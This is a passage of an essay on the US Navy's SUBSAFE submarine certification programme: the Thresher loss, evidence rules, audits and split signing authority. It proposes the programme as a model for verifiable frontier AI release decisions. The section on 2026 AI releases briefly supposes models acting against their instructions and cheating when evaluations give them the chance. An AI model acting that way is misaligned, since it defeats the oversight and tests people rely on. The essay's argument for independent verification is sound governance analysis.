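# Submarine safety certification (SUBSAFE) as a model for deciding when to release frontier AI

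## The loss of USS Thresher and the question for AI releases

SUBSAFE, the Submarine Safety Program, is the US Navy's system for certifying that a submarine will keep water out and can return to the surface if it floods. The Navy set it up in 1963, after the nuclear-powered submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April, killing all 129 people aboard. Under its central rule, an official may certify a submarine only on records of work and tests that somebody else can check. AI companies face a related decision each time they release a new model, but no comparable rule binds them. The Navy's sixty years of experience with SUBSAFE, including a fraud and some careless years, bears on whether such a rule could.

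### The last dive

Thresher was the first boat of a new class of attack submarine. Its test depth, the greatest depth at which the Navy meant it to operate, was 1,300 feet, according to published naval histories. Earlier postwar American designs had a limit of 700 feet. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard built the boat and took it back in July 1962 for repairs and alterations. The Navy was then about to set off ten-thousand-pound charges near its hull to test how well it withstood shock.

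The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963), the transcript and findings of the five officers who investigated the loss, gives the dates in that order. One of the dates must be a mistake, because the explosions came first and much of the yard's work was finding and repairing the damage from them. The yard planned six months and about 35,000 man-days, but the work took nearly nine months and more than 100,000 man-days, and the completion date slipped five times.

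Thresher left on 9 April with the rescue ship USS Skylark as escort, and began its deep dive at 7:47 the next morning. At 9:13 Skylark's crew heard over the underwater telephone: "Experiencing minor difficulties. Have positive up angle. Am attempting to blow." Two garbled messages followed, the last at 9:17 with the words "nine hundred North". A minute later the Navy's listening stations picked up a noise like a hull collapsing.

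*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), testimony to a congressional committee by the admiral then in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, describes the chain of failures that the Navy believes probably sank Thresher. A pipe joint in the engine room gave way, and sea water came in at full diving pressure. The crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop it. Spray shorted electrical gear, the reactor shut itself down, and the boat lost propulsion. The remaining way to surface was to blow compressed air into the ballast tanks to push the water out. But the air in Thresher's system was damp, and it cooled as it expanded through narrow fittings, so ice blocked the pipes. The boat took on water faster than it could expel it, and sank until the hull collapsed.

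Thresher had little margin against flooding to begin with. By the court's figures, a two-inch hole at 700 feet lets in 7.9 tons of water a minute, while the submarine's drain pump and air blow together could remove at most 13.5. A four-inch hole lets in about 32 tons a minute, and the court thought the broken pipe was between two and five inches across. At greater depths, water enters faster and the submarine can remove less of it.

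There is direct evidence for the ice from a dockside test on a sister boat, USS Tinosa. The court ordered the Navy to blow the boat's tanks, and ice blocked and burst the strainers in its air system in about thirty seconds. *USS Thresher* (Houston, 2020), a Navy account, acknowledges that nobody had tried a full blow on Thresher from test depth.

### A disputed cause

The evidence that a pipe joint failed is much weaker than the evidence for the ice. The court wrote only that the accident probably began with flooding, and it listed a faulty joint as one possible cause alongside hidden shock damage, a failed hose, a bad casting, a minor hull failure and unknown causes. It also warned that conjecture might come to be accepted as fact.

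In the main rival account, the submarine did not flood until its hull collapsed. NavSource's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* gives the fullest version. It is a letter by Bruce Rule, who analysed the Navy's seabed sound recordings in April 1963 and testified before the court. According to Rule, the electrical supply to the reactor's coolant pumps fluctuated for two minutes from 9:09 and then failed. The pumps stopped, the reactor shut down, the iced-up air system could not lift the boat, and the hull collapsed at about 2,400 feet.

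Rule has two main arguments. The first is that a jet of water at that pressure would have made a deafening noise, but the recordings contain no such noise and Skylark's crew heard none. The second is that a captain with such a jet in his engine room would not have reported "minor difficulties". The court had watched a jet of water at test-depth pressure hit a piece of electronics in a dry dock, and noted the force, the fog and the noise.

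The argument from the message is weaker than it looks. In the simulation that the court judged closest to the truth, flooding starts at about 9:09, the engines keep running for some minutes, and by 9:13 the boat has climbed to 750 feet with its bow still up. A captain in that position might well have called his difficulties minor. The quiet on the recordings is harder to explain, although it is an absence of evidence as interpreted by one analyst.

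The dispute over the cause depends largely on why the sound of the coolant pumps running at fast speed disappeared at 9:11. The court accepted that the pumps had either stopped or switched to slow speed. It favoured slow speed, which would have kept the reactor running for a time. Rule is sure they stopped. When he and the naval analyst Norman Polmar put their case at the fiftieth anniversary, the Navy replied that it still believed the joint had failed, according to The Day's *Experts*. A Navy spokeswoman stood by the court's conclusions again in The Independent's *Skipper* (2021).

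By then the public could read most of the evidence. Before a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the Navy had released 19 of more than 1,700 pages of testimony, the plaintiffs wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute (2020). The Navy began the new releases on 23 September 2020 and published the last of the court's exhibits in October 2021, according to its list of the releases, *1963* (U.S. Navy, 2020). James Bryant, the retired submarine captain who brought the suit, told the Associated Press that he had found no cover-up.

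What his team did find, and set out in a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute, was a boat that dived nearly twice as deep as its predecessors under habits from shallower days:

- The captain and his deputy, both new to deep-diving submarines, wrote the plan for the dive, and nobody senior reviewed it. They scheduled a quick two-hour test before a slower six-hour dive that would have checked equipment at stages.
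- Before the loss, the Navy had tested ballast-blowing systems only for a few seconds at a time, at shallow depth.
- In a drill at the pier shortly before the boat sailed, the crew took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak.

The papers have not settled the cause. Bryant's team thinks the boat was heavy from some mixture of leakage and poor trim when the reactor shut down, an explanation that falls between the Navy's and Rule's. They also disagree about the descent. NAVSEA's short history, *USS Thresher* (2023), describes a slow dive with stops every 100 feet, whereas Bryant says the boat went down far too quickly.

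Not knowing why Thresher sank may have helped the reforms that followed. Callaghan (1987), in *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities*, argued that because the Navy could not name one cause, it had to examine design, construction, operation and overhaul, and found faults that a narrower investigation might have missed. The pipe joints were among them. Even if Rule is right that none of the joints broke, they deserve a close look because the shipyard had tested some of them and seen the results before it released the submarine.

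### 145 joints out of 3,000

Silver brazing joins a pipe to a fitting with a silver alloy, which melts and runs into the gap between them. An inspector cannot tell from the outside how much of the gap the alloy has filled. Thresher had about 3,000 of these joints exposed to full sea pressure, and by 1962 such joints had a bad record. One had failed on USS Barbel, another Portsmouth boat, at about 650 feet in November 1960 and nearly sank it. Another parted on USS Skate under the polar ice.

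Ultrasonic testing, then new, could measure the bond. On 28 August 1962 the Bureau of Ships, the Navy's design and construction office in Washington, told Portsmouth to keep at least one ultrasonic team at work throughout the overhaul and to examine as many joints as possible. But the planners had put the job on a "not-to-delay vessel" basis, so inspectors could test only if testing did not delay the ship. They began with uninsulated joints that were easy to reach. By 29 November they had tested 145 joints from the original construction and rejected 20 of them, or 13.8 per cent.

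Sullivan rounded the rate to 14 per cent, which would mean 420 substandard joints out of 3,000. That estimate is imprecise because the inspectors sampled only 145 joints. If they had picked those joints at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate (by Wilson's formula) would run from 9.1 to 20.3 per cent, or roughly 270 to 610 joints. Even the low end is alarming, because a single failure might sink the boat.

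The inspectors did not pick joints at random, though, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The court's record includes three other surveys from the same year for comparison. The last column shows each rate applied to 3,000 joints.

| Survey | Joints tested | Rejected | Implied bad joints in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresher, hydraulic systems, spring 1962 | 115 | 7.0% | about 210 |
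| USS Sculpin, April 1962 | 387 | 22.2% | about 670 |
| USS Skipjack, August 1962 | 322 | 22.5% | about 675 |
| Thresher, original joints, to November 1962 | 145 | 13.8% | about 415 |

Portsmouth had done the Skipjack tests itself. It did not report those results to the Bureau of Ships either.

A joint could fail to meet the Bureau's standard, which required a bond over 40 per cent of the joint, and still hold. Six joints that fell short in the spring survey later survived the shock tests. Many senior officers, including the admiral who commanded the yard, reasoned that a joint that had come through some forty dives to test depth, the explosions and a pressure test was sound. The boat's record did support them, but joints on other submarines had passed their pressure tests and then failed at sea, and the ultrasonic programme existed because the older tests missed bad bonds.

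No rule settled who was right. On 29 November the yard's quality assurance staff reported the result and asked whether to strip the lagging and continue, and on 4 December the yard decided against it. The yard's commander knew the figures, and Thresher's captain received a copy of the decision. Nobody told the Bureau of Ships or anyone above the captain in the operational chain of command. Houston notes that a joint that failed the ultrasonic test needed no rework if it had passed a visual inspection and a test of the whole system.

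Vice Admiral Bernard Austin, the court's president, later told Congress that the yard commander had stopped testing because he faced a deadline and because more tests meant stripping pipes, "delaying the ship and running up the cost of the overhaul". The head of the Bureau of Ships added that procedure left such decisions to shipyard commanders. Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* reports both exchanges. The court called the 13.8 per cent a clear sign that the yard should have done more, and faulted its judgment in ending the tests. It still declined to charge any individual with negligence, which seems fair, since the yard commander had broken no rule that would have made him stop.

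The records were no better. After the Barbel accident, the yard was supposed to have inspected Thresher's piping for similar defects. Captain Edward Hamby, the officer responsible for the condition of Atlantic submarines, testified that he had "no documented evidence to indicate that this inspection was done", though people had told him it was, including an officer who died on Thresher. Bryant's team found the pressure-test records so poor that the court struggled to work out which joints the yard had tested. Portsmouth had no standard system for tracking in one place which parts workers had removed or disabled. The boat's handbook, which the Bureau had not approved, was largely copied from one for a different class.

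Thresher did, however, have many signed certifications. In 1961 the yard certified the boat's machinery as strong and well constructed, apart from listed exceptions. The U.S. Navy's index to the court's exhibits includes a letter from Thresher titled "Certification for Sea Trials", dated two days before the loss.

One exchange in the transcript suggests that more paperwork alone would be a poor remedy. A member of the court asked Captain John Guerry, the yard's production officer, why his people had tested so many more joints on Skipjack than on Thresher. Guerry answered that nobody had recorded which joint was which on Skipjack, whereas the order on Thresher was to identify every joint, and "they let paperwork bog them down". Because the work was done on a not-to-delay basis, the time spent keeping proper records left less time for testing.

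### From the inquiry to SUBSAFE

The court closed on 5 June 1963. Sullivan counted 166 findings of fact, 55 opinions and 19 recommendations in its report, although the court's own record numbers the recommendations up to 20. Many concern hardware, such as valves, air systems and switchboards. Others address the failures at Portsmouth. The court wanted builders of new submarines to test, certify and document every brazed joint above one inch in hazardous systems. Because it found that the yard had treated some specifications as goals, it asked the Bureau of Ships to make builders follow them and to approve any waiver itself. It also found that no organisation in the Navy worked solely on submarine safety, and recommended considering one to analyse safety problems and share information about them.

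The Navy created SUBSAFE on 3 June 1963. On 20 December it put the programme into force by issuing the certification criterion, which set requirements for a submarine's design, for its first certification and for keeping that certification valid. The Navy changed the criterion 37 times over the next 11 years, then compiled the result into a manual in 1974, which Sullivan said in 2003 was still the basis of the programme. SUBSAFE has stayed limited to watertight integrity and recovery from flooding. Certification relies on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning statements of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that can be verified.

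### How developers release AI models in 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and, with access to other programs, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models. Their safety staff worry that people could misuse a model, for instance to plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and that a model could act against its instructions.

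To find out how serious these risks are, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In one kind, testers put the model on a simulated company network and see how far it can break in. In another, they give it a task and a chance to cheat. Developers then add safeguards to limit harm. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users ask for, or restrict who gets access.

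A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and which results require more safeguards or a halt. The developer reports the evaluations and safeguards for a particular model in a system card, published with that model.

In a release decision, a developer decides whether to make a model available to a given group of users under given safeguards. It can, for example, give the model to a few selected partners and withhold it from everyone else. Typically, staff evaluate the model during and after training, sometimes with help from outside testers. They compare the results with the framework, strengthen the safeguards where the framework calls for it, and report their conclusions to senior managers, who decide. In the United States, no public body has to certify the model before release.

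A company with a safety framework has one clear advantage over Portsmouth in December 1962, which is that it has written down how to respond to a bad test result before seeing the results. But the same company usually writes the framework, runs most of the evaluations, keeps the records and can revise the thresholds. Readers of the system card get the company's summary of a test and can seldom check the test itself. A launch date can also limit testing, much as the sailing date did at Portsmouth.

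Under SUBSAFE, a result that nobody else can verify does not count towards certification, even if the people who report it are honest. Could the same rule govern the release of a frontier model?

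## How one submarine is certified

SUBSAFE certification covers only keeping water out and recovering from flooding. Fire, weapons, the reactor and ordinary workplace hazards can also kill a submarine's crew, but other Navy programmes cover them under their own rules. SUBSAFE also does not assess whether the submarine can carry out its military mission.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that confining SUBSAFE's extra rigour to flooding made the programme "more acceptable and practical than it might otherwise be". The shipyard collects evidence for certification throughout the roughly five years it takes to build a new submarine. The fullest public accounts of the process date from 2002 to 2012, and the Navy has renamed some of the offices involved since 2002.

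### The certification boundary

The SUBSAFE rules apply to the parts of a submarine inside its certification boundary. NASA (2002), whose staff visited Navy headquarters and shipyards to study the programme, reports that the boundary includes the pressure hull and its supporting structure, every system that contains seawater or is open to it, and the systems the crew would need to recover from flooding. Engineers mark the boundary on diagrams in a Boundary Book for each class of submarine. The valves that blow the ballast tanks are inside the boundary, and so is the trash disposal unit, because it ejects rubbish through an opening in the hull.

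The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which now does the work of the old Bureau of Ships, runs the programme. Repair staff must treat any job on the boundary between a certified part and an ordinary one as SUBSAFE work, according to NAVSEA's *Change Synopsis D4*, a list of amendments to the fleet's maintenance manual. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had moved this boundary after improving submarines' ability to recover from flooding and tightening its control of materials.

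Software has been harder to fit into the certification process. On the Seawolf class, computers drive the steering and diving controls, but the crew can fall back on hydraulics. The Virginia class relies on computers much more heavily. When NASA's team visited in 2002, the Navy was still working out how to certify that software. It had drawn up ten rules for critical functions such as flood control and the emergency blow, under a general principle that the software must never be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew. By 2019 the Navy had a separate requirements manual for computer-driven ship control, rather than simply extending the rules written for pipes and valves. NAVSEA's *Engineering and Technical Oversight* (2019), a chapter of the handbook for the officials who supervise private shipyards, lists this manual beside the SUBSAFE manual in its references.

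### Design, material, fabrication and testing

The Navy writes the SUBSAFE requirements into the contracts for designing and building the submarine. Inside the SUBSAFE boundary, it usually prescribes the method as well as the result, so a contractor needs the Navy's approval before using a different method.

Certification then covers four areas. For design, engineers must show that the drawings and specifications meet the requirements, and the Navy must keep the key drawings up to date while the submarine is in service. Material certification means controlling the metal from purchase order through delivery, storage and installation, so that the right metal ends up in the right place. Fabrication covers the work itself, including the procedures, the people and their instruments. Testing starts with single components and ends with the whole submarine at sea.

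In all four areas the Navy accepts only objective quality evidence (OQE), which is a statement of fact, in numbers or words, based on an observation, measurement or test that someone else can verify. A weld record or a form with pressure-test readings counts, but an experienced foreman's assurance that the job went well does not. Without OQE, Sullivan said, the Navy has no basis for certifying the part, however skilled the worker or good the result.

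The objective quality evidence (OQE) rule is harsh, because a yard can do a perfect job, lose the paperwork and be left with a part that nobody can certify. But the Navy had seen the alternative with Thresher, when people vouched for a piping inspection that the rule would count as not done because nobody could document it.

OQE shows that people took deliberate steps to meet a requirement, but not that the requirement was the right one. It also depends on people recording results honestly, and staff at a supplier falsified steel test results for the Navy's submarines from 1985 to 2017.

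### One weld on a seawater pipe

One example is a weld between two lengths of steel pipe that carry seawater through the engine room. The pipe is open to full sea pressure, so it lies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and the drawing specifies the steel, the type of weld and the tests the weld must pass.

The evidence starts with the steel. The purchase contract sets out the Navy's requirements, and the supplier must test each batch and send the results with it. One test measures fracture toughness, the metal's resistance to a spreading crack. The yard inspects the steel again when it arrives. At Portsmouth, NASA's team found three levels of receipt inspection, from a basic check of the type of metal to a full chemical analysis for the most critical parts. Staff then mark the material and keep it in controlled storage. Just before installation, a worker can look up the marking in a Navy database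 to confirm that the material is certified for SUBSAFE use. If the marking has rubbed off, the material may still be sound, but the worker can no longer connect it to its test results.

The welding comes next, and the yard needs an approved written procedure for this kind of joint. The welder must have documented training in that specific procedure and have passed a formal qualification test in it. The yard must also keep its instruments in a calibration programme and record their calibration. Leveson's list of these instruments includes temperature sensors, pressure gauges, torque wrenches and micrometers. If a gauge reads ten per cent high, every pressure test that relied on it is in doubt, and the yard can use the calibration record to identify those tests. When the weld is finished, the welder signs a form certifying that the work followed the requirements.

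An inspector then examines the joint without damaging it. Radiography, which works like a medical X-ray, can show a cavity or crack inside the metal. In magnetic particle testing, the inspector magnetises the steel and spreads fine iron powder over it, and the powder gathers along cracks at or near the surface. The inspector, who must be qualified for the test, records and signs the result. Later, workers fill the assembled system with water, raise it to the required pressure and look for leaks and distortion. Joint inspection and pressure testing can each find problems that the other misses. A weld with a hidden flaw may hold during the pressure test and fail years later, as some brazed joints of Thresher's era did, and a radiograph of one weld cannot show a loose flange further along the pipe.

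Someone independent of the work reviews the whole set of records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. Years later, an auditor can pick this one weld and trace it back. NASA's report gives a list of the questions such an auditor might ask:

- Who installed the part, who inspected it, and where are their training records?
- Who carried out the test, who witnessed it, and what were the tester's qualifications?
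- Where did the material come from, and where are the toughness results for its batch?

If the yard cannot answer one of these, the weld has a gap in its evidence, even if it has never leaked.

AI developers would have difficulty meeting the same standard. A system card may report that a model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests. That figure would count as objective quality evidence (OQE) only if an outsider could obtain and check the requests, the exact version of the model, the scoring rules and a record of who ran the test.

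### Why a calculated probability does not count

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight often use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways a system could fail, estimate how likely each failure is, and combine the estimates into a risk figure for the whole system. SUBSAFE rejects such figures as grounds for certification because, according to Leveson, they usually cannot be verified.

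Thresher's 3,000 brazed joints illustrate why a submarine's probability of failure is hard to verify. If engineers put the chance of any one joint failing within a year at 1 in 100,000, and the joints fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^3,000, or about 3 per cent. If the true chance for each joint is 1 in 10,000, the chance for the submarine rises to about 26 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance per joint is no higher than 1 in 100,000, the Navy would need about 300,000 joint-years of service without a failure, equal to a hundred such submarines running for a year. A large fleet might build up that record in time, but nobody has it when the first boat of a new class is waiting to sail. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because one bad brazing procedure can weaken hundreds of joints. By contrast, a second inspector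 can repeat an ultrasonic reading of a single joint the same afternoon.

The Navy and its builders use probabilities outside certification. At Electric Boat, one of the two American companies that build submarines, NASA's team found staff predicting failure rates, drawing fault trees and simulating how often equipment would be available. They also graded hazards by likelihood and consequence on a five-by-five grid. Navy maintenance planners used failure data from several classes of submarine to relax schedules from the late 1960s that had proved far too cautious. These methods help people decide what to build and how often to service it, but they do not replace a missing test record when the submarine comes up for certification.

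This approach has drawbacks. SUBSAFE aims for what the Navy calls maximum reasonable assurance, which means demonstrated conformity to requirements. A submarine can meet every requirement and still be unsafe if the requirements are incomplete. Fixed limits are also crude. Under the bond standard of Thresher's day, a joint with a 41 per cent bond passed and one with 39 per cent failed, although the two would hold about equally well. A probabilistic study can show which weaknesses matter most and draw attention to combinations of failures that no single requirement covers.

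The Navy can accept that burden because its requirements come from long experience. Engineers write the specification for each new class by revising the previous one to address problems found in building and operating those submarines. NASA's team looked for a single document of basic safety criteria for submarine design and found none; the latest ship specification served as the standard. AI developers have only a few years of releases to learn from, and a new model may fail in ways that earlier ones did not, so writing the requirements may be harder for them than collecting the evidence.

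### Two approvals

A submarine needs one approval for sea trials and another for unrestricted operations, in which it may dive to its full authorised depth in normal service. The table shows the usual order of events for a new submarine, as NASA's team recorded it at Electric Boat.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Module checks | The Navy's local supervisors audit each section of the submarine as the yard completes it |
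| Phase I audit | Headquarters auditors may check the hull, valves and piping once the modules are together |
| Phase II audit | Headquarters auditors make their final check, typically four to six weeks before the fast cruise |
| Fast cruise | The crew runs the submarine alone at the pier, with no outside contact |
| Alpha and Bravo sea trials | The crew tests the submarine at sea in small steps, starting within a week of the fast cruise |
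| Dry dock | The yard does any necessary work |
| Charlie sea trials | The crew completes the trials, and the yard delivers the submarine |

Auditors record each fault on an audit card. The yard has to resolve certain cards to NAVSEA's satisfaction before the fast cruise can start.

For the first approval, the programme manager, who is responsible for the submarine's cost, schedule and quality, collects the documents listed on a formal checklist. The technical authority and the SUBSAFE office review them. The programme manager then presents them to the certifying official, a senior officer who reviews them, hears and resolves any dissent and, if satisfied, certifies the submarine for sea trials only.

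Some of the evidence can come only from sea trials, because a yard can test a pipe at full pressure on land but cannot take the finished submarine to test depth at the pier. The first approval therefore allows a limited and carefully planned risk, which Navy managers and designers often share by joining the trials. After successful trials, officials review the submarine again before they authorise unrestricted operations. The sequence from fast cruise to delivery typically takes about three months.

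Thresher sank during a sea trial with 17 civilians aboard. Sea trials are still dangerous, so the evidence gathered beforehand has to be good enough to justify holding one.

### Keeping the certification valid

Suppose that two years later a mechanic has to remove the section of pipe containing the weld to reach a pump. The pipe has passed its pressure test, but that result no longer applies once the mechanic loosens a joint. The Navy deals with this through re-entry control, which applies to any work that disturbs, or might disturb, a certified part.

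Before the mechanic starts, someone has to authorise the job and write down the work to be done and the standard it must meet. The mechanic follows the instructions and signs for the work. Someone independent checks that the paperwork is complete, and reviewers go through the test results. The yard can close the re-entry and treat the part as certified again only after they have verified every signature and certificate. Sullivan called the procedure the backbone of keeping a submarine certified. It begins well before delivery, with the first inspection that prepares a component for testing, because building work can easily disturb something another team has already tested.

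Re-entry control produces a lot of paperwork. The Portsmouth yard had to finish 95 per cent of its re-entry packages before it could ask headquarters for a certification audit. SUBSAFE has not lightened the paperwork that slowed the inspectors on Thresher, but incomplete records can now hold up the submarine.

Parts also wear out when nobody touches them. Maintenance requirement cards list periodic inspections and tests of critical equipment and structure, including how, where and how often to do each one and what result is acceptable. The crew does some inspections, and others have to be done in a shipyard. According to Leveson, the system grew out of a request to keep USS Queenfish in service for an extra year in 1969. The Navy now relies on it to justify letting submarines continue to dive to test depth. If a submarine misses a required inspection and NAVSEA doesn't approve a waiver, NAVSEA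 can forbid the submarine to submerge.

The Navy also runs two kinds of audit. A certification audit examines the evidence for one submarine at the end of construction or a major overhaul. Auditors spot-check a planned sample of the work and inspect some of the installed equipment. They also trace a few critical components in depth, as described for the weld, including at least three after an overhaul.

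An audit that traces only three components can easily miss a fault. If 5 per cent of a submarine's components had faulty records, an auditor who picked three at random would have only about a 14 per cent chance of finding one, and would need to trace 59 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Auditors do not choose at random, and the broader spot-check improves the odds, but an audit of this size is better at revealing a careless yard than at finding a single bad weld. The Navy seems to have reached a similar view, since Leveson lists among its lessons that nobody can "audit in" requirements that the workforce has not met.

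A functional audit judges whether an organisation, such as a shipyard or an engineering office, can produce parts that the Navy can certify. The team reviews the organisation's policies and procedures and watches work in progress. These audits take place every two years, according to *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, a set of slides that Rear Admiral David Duryea presented in 2012. Each organisation audits itself first so that it can compare its findings with the visiting team's. Only qualified firms may work on board submarines, and a firm that fails its audit can lose its place on the list that the Navy issues each year. Companies that supply new material are exempt from this system, and the Navy controls them through its purchasing rules.

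Leveson puts a typical audit team at 20 to 30 people. About 80 per cent are peers from other organisations in the programme, and the rest come from NAVSEA headquarters. The auditors start by assuming that the organisation complies and record a deficiency only if it has clearly breached a requirement, although they can also suggest improvements. Peers know where the shortcuts are, and they take good ideas back to their own organisations. Their hosts may soon audit them in turn, which could make them more careful or more lenient.

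Until 1986 the Navy audited only individual ships. It began auditing organisations as well, including its own headquarters, after deciding that it had grown complacent and that the ship audits were not thorough enough. Under the older system, auditors could correct one submarine's records without changing the habits that would produce the same faults in the next.

A maintenance period of less than six months does not require a certification audit by headquarters. Instead, the yard's quality staff and the submarine's operating command audit the work, and the functional audits check whether this arrangement is sound.

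### Departures from a requirement

Sooner or later a part fails to meet its specification, and replacing it would take months. Suppose a radiograph of the weld shows a cavity just over the permitted size. This is a non-conformance, and the yard can either repair the weld or ask for a waiver or deviation, which is written permission to depart from the requirement.

At a private shipyard, the Navy's waterfront chief engineer usually makes the first decision. Under NAVSEA's handbook, this engineer can decide whether work conforms, how serious a departure is, and what to do about it. Local engineers can settle some cases within written limits, but others go to the technical authority at headquarters. The programme manager, who would benefit most from a quick answer, cannot waive a SUBSAFE requirement alone.

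The engineer who approves the departure has to identify the risk and explain why it is acceptable. Approval can come with conditions, and NASA's examples for submarines in service include a repair on return to port, a depth limit and a speed limit. A depth limit makes sense for a doubtful weld because it reduces the pressure on the joint until the yard can replace it. The Navy is stricter with new submarines and rarely waives a SUBSAFE technical requirement for them.

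The signed approval then joins the weld record and test results in the submarine's OQE, where auditors and the certifying official can find it. The handbook also provides for assessing the combined effect of non-conformances, since individually harmless departures may be harmful together.

SUBSAFE therefore still involves some judgement about risk, even though it does not allow certification on a calculated risk. The engineer deciding whether a cavity is acceptable has to estimate what it might do, and two good engineers could disagree. SUBSAFE keeps such judgements exceptional and records who made each one. Under the present rules, each of the 20 joints that Portsmouth rejected on Thresher would have needed a repair or a signed departure. If the requirements had also called for an ultrasonic record of every joint, Thresher could not have been certified, because the inspectors never reached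 about 2,855 of them.

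## Who signs for a submarine and who can stop it

In December 1962 the commander of Portsmouth Naval Shipyard was responsible both for Thresher's sailing date and for the state of its pipe joints. He ended the ultrasonic tests without needing agreement from anyone outside the yard. The Navy now divides that kind of decision among a programme manager, an engineer and a safety official, and any one of them can hold up a submarine.

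### The certification meeting

At the certification meeting, the programme manager presents the evidence to the certifying official and attests that the submarine is in satisfactory condition for sea trials or, at the later review, for unrestricted operations. A representative of the technical authority and one from the Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office, which runs SUBSAFE, must also be present and agree. Sullivan told Congress that each participant can stop the process until "an identified issue is satisfactorily resolved". Before approving, the certifying official must discuss and resolve any dissent and confirm that everyone agrees.

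Under this procedure, an engineer with a doubt must either raise it or concur in front of the official, because silence doesn't count as agreement. The objection must concern a specific issue, which gives the others something to investigate. Sullivan did not explain what happens if the parties stay deadlocked, although the ship design directorate, which he headed, had final authority over technical requirements.

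The certifying official is not a neutral judge. For a new submarine, it is the Program Executive Officer for Submarines, the admiral who is in charge of buying them and oversees the programme manager. After a major overhaul, it is the Deputy Commander for Undersea Warfare, whose directorate includes both the safety office and the technical representative at the meeting. When NASA (2002) studied the programme, Rear Admiral Phil Davis held both posts. The safety office and the managers building new submarines therefore both reported through him, although NASA's team described the safety office as having an independent path to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer. The technical representative was in a stronger position because their authority came from the ship design directorate, which Davis did not run.

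More people have a say after an overhaul. NASA's team listed seven parties that had to agree before the crew could begin the fast cruise, a rehearsal at the pier. They included the shipyard, the submarine's squadron and its crew, so people who would sail on the boat could object. NAVSEA then vouches only for the work done in the yard. The fleet commander responsible for the submarine confirms that the rest of it is still certified and reinstates certification for the whole boat.

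### The three-legged stool

People in the programme call the division of powers the "three-legged stool", according to Leveson. The programme manager may choose only among options that the technical authority has accepted, so that cost and schedule pressure don't erode safety. For the weld with the oversized cavity, the engineers might accept a repair, a new section of pipe, or a temporary depth limit. The programme manager can pick the cheapest of these, but can't decide to leave the weld alone and let the submarine dive as usual.

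The safety office's engineers can challenge the programme manager for cutting corners and the technical authority for approving something the requirements do not allow. On a new submarine, the technical authority and the safety office must both agree to waive a SUBSAFE technical requirement. An engineer who has grown too used to granting exceptions therefore has to persuade someone whose job is to enforce the rules.

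The Navy set up this third party as an independent office only in September 1985, 22 years into the programme, during a review of whether SUBSAFE was still being applied with discipline. Leveson lists among the programme's lessons that the people who verify compliance must have equal standing with the programme managers and the technical authority. Without that standing, a junior inspector who finds a fault may be overruled.

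Three reviewers help most when they don't tend to miss the same things. If each independently missed one serious gap in ten, all three would miss only one in a thousand. But if they all relied on the same misleading summary, they could miss the same gaps, and the combined rate might stay close to one in ten. The safety office reduces this risk by sending its own auditors to the submarine and the yard, so it does not depend entirely on the programme manager's package.

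The programme managers have some influence over the rules because they sit on the steering group that approves or rejects changes to SUBSAFE policy, alongside admirals and senior civilians with safety and technical responsibilities. They can argue there that a requirement is wasteful, but they cannot drop it for their own submarine.

The Navy manages reactor safety differently. Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the ships' nuclear plants, keeps programme management and technical control under one director, and both its project officers and its technical directors are responsible for safety. Its separate safety group takes part in design and operating decisions as an equal, rather than imposing requirements afterwards. Staff must take minority opinions to the top, and NASA's team reported that they could do so without retribution. When the team visited, Naval Reactors had never had a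 reactor accident. The three-party division is therefore not the only arrangement that can work, even on the same submarine.

### Names on the record

Many other people vouch for parts of the submarine before the programme manager vouches for all of it. The table is based on Sullivan's account.

| Who | What they vouch for |
|---|---|
| Worker | This job followed its requirements |
| Person authorising work on a certified part | This job may go ahead, to this written standard |
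| Warranted engineer | Technical decisions in a defined field, including approved departures |
| Contractor | Its work complies with SUBSAFE |
| Navy supervisor | The contractor's work complies |
| Programme manager | The submarine is in a satisfactory condition for the next stage |

The certificate for Thresher's machinery as a whole was too broad to test easily. A welder today signs for one joint and one written procedure, so an inspector can check whether the record is true and an investigator knows whom to ask. A determined liar can still sign a false record, although doing so can be a crime. Leveson describes the personal integrity of the people involved as the foundation of the programme.

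A technical warrant gives a named engineer formal authority over a defined subject. The engineer sets the standards for that subject, makes the decisions and answers for them. If a departure from a standard later causes trouble, the Navy knows who judged the risk acceptable. The warrant also protects the engineer, because a programme manager who dislikes a decision cannot simply ask another engineer for a different one.

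The chief engineer in the Navy's office at each private shipyard holds one of these warrants. That engineer reports to the Navy supervisor at the yard and also to the Navy's chief engineer in Washington. The second reporting line matters because the supervisor also wants the submarine finished. According to the NAVSEA handbook for these offices, the main goal of their engineering oversight is to see that ships meet their requirements and are delivered "on time and within cost".

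The programme manager also has a representative at the yard. According to NAVSEA's *Project Oversight* (2021), another chapter of the handbook, this person reports directly to the programme manager and administratively to the Navy supervisor, and must balance the needs of the two. Tension between schedule and compliance therefore arises in the local office long before the meeting in Washington.

The contractor certifies its own work first. The Navy supervisor's staff watch critical jobs, audit the contractor and then certify the work to headquarters. Leveson quotes a saying from the programme, "Trust everybody, but check up." Before recommending a submarine for certification, the supervisor's engineers review the test data, drawing changes and approved departures from specification. They also confirm that the contractor has either finished and tested each piece of technical work or properly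 deferred it.

Every site that does SUBSAFE work has a SUBSAFE director, who is supposed to verify compliance independently. In some of the Navy's shipyard offices, however, the director reports to the chief engineer, some of whose decisions the director has to check. Audits from headquarters offer some protection against this, but they happen only periodically, while the director is on site every day.

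### Bad news within 24 hours

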